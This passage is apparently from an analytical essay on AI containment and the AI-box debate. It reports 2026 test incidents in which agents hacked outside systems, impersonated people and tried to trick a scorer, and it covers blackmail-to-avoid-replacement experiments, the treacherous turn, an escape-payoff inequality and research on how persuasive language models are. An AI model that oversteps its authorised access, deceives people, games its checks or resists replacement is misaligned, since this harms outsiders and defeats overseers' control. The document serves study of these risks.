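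How much of this an agent can do depends on its sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandboxes in which the company trains and tests its models as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation. OpenAI turns off internet access for some tasks and, for others, lets agents delegate work to one another.

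Consumer products can give a model access to much more personal material. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Microsoft and Apple already promote AI that sees a user's email, photos and calendar, and they call the idea of laboratories boxing advanced AI "quaint". They expect commercial pressure to keep widening this access, because an AI that can read email and use the web makes more money, and a company that held back would lose ground to a more reckless one.

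### The test breaches of 2026

The containment researchers wanted a box mainly for testing. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) agreed with Vinge that confinement would not work in the long run, but hoped it would let people test an AGI until they could make it safe in other ways. They also had doubts about the available tools, because critical vulnerabilities had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they looked at.

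In 2026 four developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skill. Their task was to break into something, but not into those systems.

OpenAI's case, in July, was by far the largest. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review of the week from 7 to 13 July by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

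The agents got out through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. This fits the usefulness argument well, although no Alice took part. OpenAI left an opening because the agents needed one for their work, so nobody had to talk the company into it. The incident is also relevant to the counterfactual oracle, which is safe only if it cannot tamper with its scorer. The most common reason Greenblatt reports for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so as to trick it or tamper with it.

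OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) identifies six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model entered the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs involved three models and three organisations. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2016 that disconnecting a laboratory from the internet is harder than it sounds, partly because developers may create unintended connections while working around technical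 problems.

Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models got onto the internet. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* dates the Google case to May 2026 and quotes the company as saying the model stopped in all three instances. In CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Meta reports one breach and attributes the internet access to an error by Irregular. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark. The number of victims is uncertain because Anthropic's and Google's lists may overlap. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a real company shared its name with a fictional target, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes the same coincidence in one of Google's.

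None of these accounts describes a model persuading a person to grant it access. One of OpenAI's agents proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and invited the other agents to consent or object. Another agent rejected the idea as social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into granting access. Greenblatt reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". His representative example of the worst cases is an agent that proposed a harmful software change under a misleading description. A human reviewer normally has to approve such a change, so this was a small attempt to get past a gatekeeper, but he does not report that anyone approved it.

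One of the Anthropic incidents also involved deception. Claude Mythos 5 published disguised software, which ran on 15 outside systems. At least one of them was an automatic scanner, which installed the software without the model having to convince anyone. The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* mentions other tests, by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models tried to get into services by creating fake online identities and impersonating real people.

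The clearest case of persuasion in OpenAI's account was between two agents. One had held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Persuading it did not require a superhuman argument. Other agents read the same board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part.

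These cases are poor evidence about whether the models could have persuaded a human gatekeeper, because the tests rewarded attacks on computers and included no gatekeeper. The developers had also switched off some of the safeguards used in their public products. OpenAI later found that running the models with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test by a factor of more than 100. But the cases do show that a model with tools can get out without going through a person, a possibility the 2002 dialogue ruled out.

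Since July, OpenAI has been narrowing the channels again by building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access, which it reports has caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its containment is no longer light in Babcock and colleagues' terms. Meanwhile, Anthropic has opened a research preview of a standard that would let agents safely operate physical devices, starting with a group of scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers.

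## Are today's models strategic adversaries that want to get out?

However persuasive an AI is, it will not try to talk its way out of a box unless it has a reason to leave. The speakers in the 2002 dialogue assume that their AI wants to leave, but the models that reached outside computers during the 2026 tests were working on hacking exercises that people had set.

### Why almost any goal could make freedom useful

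In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument that many later writers rely on. Suppose a robot's only goal is to win at chess. It can't win once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to acquire more. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, such a robot would even try to break into other machines and copy itself, and it wouldn't need to dislike captivity to do so. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that the same few means, including survival, resources and freedom to act, are useful for very different final goals.

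The same reasoning gives the AI a motive to hide its plans. If its keepers learn that it would leave given the chance, they will guard it more closely or shut it down. A clever AI would therefore cooperate until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. Bostrom named this switch the treacherous turn.

A simple inequality shows when an attempt to get out is worthwhile. Let *b* be the AI's chance of reaching its goal if it stays in the box, and *f* its chance if it gets out. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *c* the AI's chance of reaching its goal after a failed attempt. The attempt is worthwhile if

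*sf* + (1 − *s*)*c* > *b*

Suppose that *f* is 0.95 and that a failed attempt leads to shutdown, so *c* is zero. If the AI has a 90 percent chance of reaching its goal inside the box (*b* = 0.9), it should try to leave only if *s* is above about 95 percent. If *b* is only 5 percent, it should try once *s* passes about 5 percent. If the AI can return to its task after a failed attempt with its chances unchanged, any chance of success is enough as long as *f* is greater than *b*.

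To behave like this, a real system would need stable goals that last long enough for escape to help achieve them. An AI whose only goal is to translate the letter in front of it would gain little from getting out. The system would also have to understand its situation, including who its keepers are and how they would react if they knew its plans. And it would have to plan across the whole conversation, so that a harmless remark in the first hour could prepare for a request in the tenth.

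### Blackmail at a fictional company

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would harm their employer to protect themselves or their goals. They placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model managed a company's email and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. It could send messages without approval, and nobody told it to threaten anyone.

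Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs. The rate was 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Several models also used blackmail when they faced replacement, even though the company's plans did not conflict with their assigned goal. This is harder to explain by instrumental reasoning, because a model that cared only about its goal would have little reason to fight a successor that could pursue that goal equally well.

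The set-up was highly artificial. The researchers deliberately closed off less harmful options, leaving the model to choose between causing harm and failing. They also put the affair and the deadline close together in a small set of emails, where a model trained on human fiction could easily recognise a plot. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The researchers knew of no such behaviour in actual use. Their results are evidence that models can choose harmful means without being instructed to, but they do not establish how often models would do so in an ordinary office.

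### The British tests of July 2026

A year later, a model deceived real people in a test that nobody had designed to provoke deception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was comparing two simulated networks it uses to measure models' hacking skill. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made a total of 122 runs, and in ten of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

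Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, or about 3 percent, and the other five models did so in none of the remaining 44 of the 122 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A single agent also took most of the 19 out-of-bounds actions in one sustained effort.

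That agent had mistaken an unrelated project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for part of the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* traces the mistake to coincidental matches between keywords and network records. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code to the project. The maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the people involved and invented false identities to press for approval. It also sent deceptive emails to real developers.

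SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on a Reuters interview, reports that a bystander, University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, publicly warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent altered its code to look harmless and argued with him, and its second account joined in, posing as an independent user who had reviewed the change. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI, and he told Reuters that the two accounts' replies made him begin to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with the help of another copy of Claude, and confirmed that it contained malware. The maintainer refused the change and closed the request.

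AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it wrote that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance. According to a diagram in its technical report, described on the software developer Willison's blog (2026), the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a suspicious outsider tested the agent's code. AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

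AISI noted that it had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to stay off other people's systems or to avoid deceiving anyone. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets. In a number of runs, AISI had also misconfigured the instructions, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the rules. In the inequality, *b* was then close to zero, and an agent that expected to fail anyway had little to lose. The misconfiguration doesn't explain every case, because in some runs agents broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

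No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the agents didn't want to get out. They already had internet access, so breaking into AISI's network would have added little to what they could do.

Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* mentions that some commentators suspect the earlier disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI were publicity stunts for powerful products. It would be hard to argue this about the British case, because a government body reported it and a student uninvolved in the test had argued with the agent in public.

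### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

If Mythos 5 sincerely believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it misjudged where the exercise ended and did not intend to deceive a real person. Its written reasoning is inconsistent on this point. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the agent as first ruling out one method because "causing real-world harm" was "completely off the table". The agent then wavered on whether its surroundings were simulated. It continued the attack even after concluding that "the consequences are genuine".

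*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether the model's view of its targets affected what it did. When the record of a run grows too long for a model to process at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious change, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. They also asked it separately about the situation.

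With about four additions, Mythos 5 mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 out of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

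Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid justifications the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to carry on. Mythos 5 also produced more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

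Anthropic had to revise its explanation for similar reasons. In July it attributed its models' break-ins to a belief that their targets were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package while insisting that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of evidence from that run to fresh copies of the same model, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the evidence came from a real system.

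Some other models also showed this behaviour, but none as often as Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had failed at a hacking exercise and could attack an uninvolved outsider instead. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason models gave for holding back.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
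|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but they gave different reasons. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical difficulties, so it might attack more often if attacking became easier.

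The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In Anthropic's own simulation of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic restarted the British run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 percent of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent.

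### How closely the models fit the classical picture

These agents' goals are stable enough within a single run. The British agent kept up its campaign for more than a day, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. But the goals came from the instructions, and these accounts give no sign that an agent carried a goal of its own from one run to the next. The models are also inconsistent about what they will accept. Mythos 5 called the attack harmful when asked about it but carried it out while working on a task. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then found excuses for doing it in a simulated business. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would explain the inconsistency without the deliberate deception we might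 expect from a strategic adversary.

The models' awareness of their situation is uneven. One of Anthropic's internal research models spent much of its run testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly decided that it was in a full replica. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly stated in 89 percent of the British simulations that the results it was receiving were fabricated, which was a problem for its examiners. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of its runs that somebody might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as people intend. The newer Claude models suspect this far more often.

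Planning is the condition that current agents meet best. The agent on GitHub decided to have its second account post a few minutes after the first, so the support would look independent. This is the kind of planning across a conversation that the 2002 claim requires, though the agent had the wrong target and failed to persuade its gatekeeper.

The treacherous turn requires an AI to deceive its own keepers, and the evidence for that is thinner. The British agent lied to the maintainer and the bystander, who were outsiders. AISI explains the agent's use of an anonymity network as a way around GitHub's restrictions. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in the four earlier incidents. It did find that Mythos 5 more readily admitted its actions might have done harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. That suggests the model is somewhat sensitive to who is watching,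 but it falls far short of showing a secret plan to escape.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested for disloyalty more directly, by checking whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. A model that planned to escape would have a motive for sabotage, because safety research might prevent its escape. The researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage.

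### An assigned task or a wish for freedom

According to AISI, the agent took every action in order to complete its task. Nobody told it to deceive, and deception "emerged as a by-product". In its own incidents, Anthropic similarly found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, sees an old problem in which machines achieve the goals they are given in ways their designers did not intend. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks calling this "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions that made it possible.

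Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI systems, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same incidents. Agents from several developers repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when these looked useful, even though the developers have billions of dollars in financial incentives to prevent this. He thinks people should take this "extremely seriously", but he accepts that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

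Mitchell and AISI may be right about the agents' motives, but that would not refute the classical argument. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't want freedom either. It resists and acquires things because doing so helps it win at chess, just as the British agent deceived people because it thought this would help it find the protected data. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 sought money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to get an email address so that it could publish its package. An AI that needed a gatekeeper's permission to finish its work might pressure him for the same reason, and he would then face an adversary for as long as the task lasted.

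But the classical argument also implies that a capable AI would seek general-purpose advantages, such as money for later use or copies of itself beyond its keepers' reach, and would guard them against anyone who tried to take them away. The agents of 2026 instead looked for what the next step required. When Mythos 5 failed to get the money for a phone number, it switched to a free, disposable email provider and continued its task. The accounts that one British agent left for others come closer to a lasting resource, but they were for the same exercise.

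If an agent deceives only for the sake of its task, a gatekeeper can often remove the motive by changing the task, clarifying its limits or making it solvable. The "DO NOT ATTACK" section stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs, and Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An AI that wanted freedom for its own long-term purposes would only learn from such an instruction that it had to be more careful.

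Researchers could look for this difference by giving a model many unrelated jobs, each with an opportunity to gain access or money that the job doesn't require. A model that only pursues its tasks should usually ignore the opportunity, while one with lasting aims should take it repeatedly, whatever the job. They could also check what the model does after a task ends. If it keeps its passwords, leaves itself a way back in, or resists a shutdown, it cannot be doing so to complete the task. Anthropic's reports so far point away from such aims. Its internal research model stopped attacking as soon as it realised that its target was real, although it continued in most replays. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found that it couldn't. A system scheming to stay active would be unlikely to try to abandon its task.

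These experiments would be convincing only if the model could not tell that it was being tested. A patient adversary would decline every opportunity it recognised as a test, and would get the same score as a model with no wish to leave. Järviniemi and colleagues already face this problem. The Claude models that behaved best in their scenarios were also much better than Mythos 5 at noticing that the scenarios were tests of alignment, so they cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Examining models' internal activity might eventually settle this, but Anthropic's comparisons of Mythos 5's internal activity with its statements have so far given only weak evidence that the two sometimes differ.

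## How persuasive are language models, and could any machine persuade anyone?

To get past its gatekeeper, an AI needs the skill as well as a reason to try. Person2 took that skill for granted in 2002, but researchers can now measure part of it. By 2026, language models were changing more opinions in text conversations than champion debaters did. But the people in those conversations had nothing to guard, unlike a gatekeeper, whose job is to refuse.

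### What the claim about any gatekeeper requires

A superintelligence could persuade any gatekeeper to release it only if all of the following are true:

- For every gatekeeper, some series of messages exists that would lead that person to release the AI.
- The AI can find those messages.
- It can find and deliver them in the time it has.
- They work even on a gatekeeper who knows what the AI is trying to do.

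The AI could use different messages for different gatekeepers, so no single message has to work on everyone. But all four conditions must hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each condition is equally likely once the ones above it hold, each must have a probability of at least about 84 percent for release to be more likely than not.

Fraudsters talk careful savers into emptying their accounts, and cults have persuaded recruits to give up their families and sometimes their lives. Many victims would have said beforehand that it could not happen to them. If ordinary humans can do this, it is hard to believe that no possible message would persuade a laboratory employee to let an AI out. The number of possible messages is also enormous. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 30,000 words in two hours. Even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, the number of possible texts of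 that length is a 1 followed by 120,000 zeros.

Neither argument shows that every gatekeeper could be persuaded. Fraudsters approach thousands of people and concentrate on those who respond, so their success shows only that some people can be persuaded. And a huge number of possible texts need not include one that would work on a particular gatekeeper, just as the infinite set of even numbers contains no odd ones. For example, no text could persuade a gatekeeper who never reads the screen.

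A gatekeeper can also refuse without having an answer to the AI's argument. A beginner facing a chess master has to move, but the gatekeeper can leave things as they are. A recovering alcoholic can admit that a friend argues well for having a drink and still say no. If the gatekeeper adopts a policy of refusing whatever the argument, arguing better doesn't directly help the AI. It would have to weaken the gatekeeper's wish to keep the policy, perhaps by wearing him out or making him ashamed of it. Some confident players of the AI-box game gave in, but others held out.

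A defender of the claim might answer that it was never about people who ignore the AI. That is reasonable, but each such exception means "any" covers fewer people. If we also exclude people who read the messages without engaging and people who engage but never act on an argument, the claim is only that a superintelligence could persuade everyone who is open to persuasion.

If the right messages do exist, a better mind should be more likely to find them, because it can consider more candidates and judge them more accurately. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of this idea in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. The researchers measured each model's persuasive impact as the average shift in people's agreement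 with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. In some conditions, the model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would persuade best. This search added 2.3 points to the impact of models that anyone can download, but only about 0.6 points to that of the leading commercial models.

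If the persuasiveness of possible replies follows a bell curve, searching through more of them brings diminishing returns. The best of 12 random replies would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average and the best of a million about 4.9, so considering some 80,000 times as many replies would only roughly triple the gain. A superintelligence would do much better if a few replies were far more persuasive than the curve predicts, but it would also have to recognise them. A chess program can learn which moves win by playing millions of games against itself, but a boxed AI cannot practise on the real gatekeeper, because a failed attempt would put him on his guard. It could practise on a simulated gatekeeper, but the simulation would be only as good as the AI's information about him.

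As with Vinge's prisoner, fast thinking would give the AI time to prepare, but it would gain more from a gatekeeper who stays in the job for years. A gatekeeper with a one in a thousand chance of giving in each day would have about a 67 percent chance of giving in within three years. This assumes that the daily risk stays constant, which is doubtful. Someone who has said no for a year is probably harder to persuade than most people, and he has already heard many of the AI's best arguments.

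There are also reasons to expect a warning to help the gatekeeper. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes the persuasion knowledge model, a theory that people who recognise a message as an attempt to persuade them may resist or reinterpret it. A clever adversary would allow for this, for example by asking for nothing until the gatekeeper had relaxed. At least one experiment has tried to measure how much a warning helps.

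### The contest with champion debaters

The best evidence on how models compare with skilled humans comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. One danger they had in mind was that an AI with its own aims might sway the people who audit it, which is close to the gatekeeper's situation. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They registered their designs and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results.

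In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to rely on information. Their average impact was about 13 points.

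| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Persuasive impact | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median) | 6.9 | 5.9 |

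The humans had both help and incentives to do well. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, and the best persuader in each group except the random laypeople won £1,000. The table's figure for the AI's lead over the coached debaters comes only from their own experiment. Measured the same way, the AI had led them by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used 54 percent more factual claims, but they improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

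No individual human did better than the AI either. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Matching some of the world's best debaters is still impressive, but the AI's superhuman performance depended on writing more text, faster. A laboratory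 could impose the same limits to reduce a boxed AI's influence.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text mattered because it carried more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. The number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive impact across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent, so false claims seem to have helped as well. How strongly participants suspected a partner of making things up had almost no connection with the share of the partner's claims that were false. These correlations do not establish why more claims go with more persuasion. People may add up the arguments, be more likely to find one that suits them, or take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

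The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, though participants could lose at most £1 by agreeing with it.

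The effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's impact on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' impact from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. This fading would not matter if a gatekeeper had already opened the box, but an AI that had to build up trust over months would probably have to keep renewing its influence.

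### Why an earlier review found no difference

Hölbling and colleagues found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. They combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared the two directly, and obtained 12 separate comparisons. On average, the models were ahead by 2 percent of a standard deviation (*g* = 0.02). The 95 percent interval ran from −0.05 to 0.09, so the data were also compatible with a slight human advantage.

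This is compatible with the later results because the two sets of studies compared different things. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants only read a single fixed message. In the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the gain was 52 percent. Five of the 12 comparisons used the older models GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the reviewers stopped collecting studies in May 2025, before the contest with the debaters began.

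Single messages also remove the AI's advantage over the debaters. A human can spend an hour writing one message, and in five of the 12 comparisons the messages had fewer than 200 words, so the model could not make many claims. The review may therefore have found a tie for much the same reason as the experiment with the slowed AI did.

The results behind this average also differed widely between studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76 percent of the variation was real rather than due to chance. When they considered model type, format and subject together, conversations came out well ahead of single messages, but they warn that a calculation with so many factors and only 12 data points can easily fit noise. Their review is good evidence that AI does not have a persuasive advantage in every setting. It is weak evidence about how the leading models of 2026 would do in a long conversation,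 which is what a box with a text terminal allows.

### Where the skill comes from

Person2 expected the AI to be persuasive because its superior mind would understand a human mind well enough to take it over. If so, models should become much more persuasive as they become more capable, and information about the person should help them a great deal. The experiments support both predictions only weakly.

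In measurements so far, persuasiveness has risen only slowly with model size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that ten times as much computing power in training adds 1.6 points of persuasive impact. At that rate, another 20 points would take more than 12 tenfold increases. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed their post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves after it has learned from its main body of text. A superintelligence would be more than a larger language model, so we can't predict its persuasiveness from this trend.

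The researchers also estimated that the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal information, using the methods of 2025, could move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. They mention theories of communication that there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. If such limits exist, a better mind would reach them sooner but could not pass them. But nobody has found where these limits are, and an estimate based on the models of 2025 does not establish them for a mind that works differently.

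At first, the evidence on personal information looked better for Person2's picture. Salvi and colleagues had people debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some of these opponents personal information about the person they were debating. In the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people's odds of moving towards their opponent's position were 81.7 percent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. That would raise a one in three chance of moving to about 48 percent. When neither had the information, the odds were 21.3 percent higher against GPT-4, a difference small enough to be chance. The version published in 2025 gives 81.2 percent instead of 81.7.

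Those percentages compare GPT-4 with humans. Dividing one result by the other suggests that personal information raised GPT-4's own odds by about half, but with only 150 debates in each condition, the uncertainty is large. Hackenburg and colleagues directly compared models with and without personal information, using far more people, and found a gain of 0.43 points. None of their three methods of personalisation added more than one point. The personal information was limited to people's initial views, their reasons, and nine facts such as age and party. A superintelligence with years of someone's private messages might gain more from personalisation, but the large effect many people feared has not appeared so far.

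Instructions and training made more difference. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the other person's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts by several models. Training a small model on examples of persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations over an earlier version of the same model. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments made no measurable difference. GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones, even though the researchers had tailored them to each reader's profile.

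It is not yet clear which kind of training works. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, but this did not reliably make them more persuasive. Still, both groups found that an ordinary model could become more persuasive without becoming larger, so persuasive skill can to some extent increase without a matching increase in general intelligence.

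Models also lean towards facts and logic when nobody asks them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compared models' answers in 6,000 simulated conversations, in which users wanted information or advice, with popular human comments on the same questions. Appeals to logic appeared in 69 percent of the models' turns but only 23 percent of the human comments. Humans relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony, and only they made threats. The study counted techniques and did not measure whether anybody changed their mind. It suggests that today's models learned a different style of persuasion from the one that worked in some AI-box games, where a player might plead or use emotional blackmail.

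So the persuasive skill that researchers have found comes from learning on a vast body of human writing and producing relevant claims very quickly, neither of which requires special insight into one person's mind. Facts should have the most effect on people who know little about a subject. The AI's lead over human persuaders in 2026 was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. In Yudkowsky's rules, the gatekeeper knows the AI project intimately, so facts should have less effect. A superintelligence might have other methods, but the success of current models is poor evidence for methods they do not use.

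### When people follow bad advice

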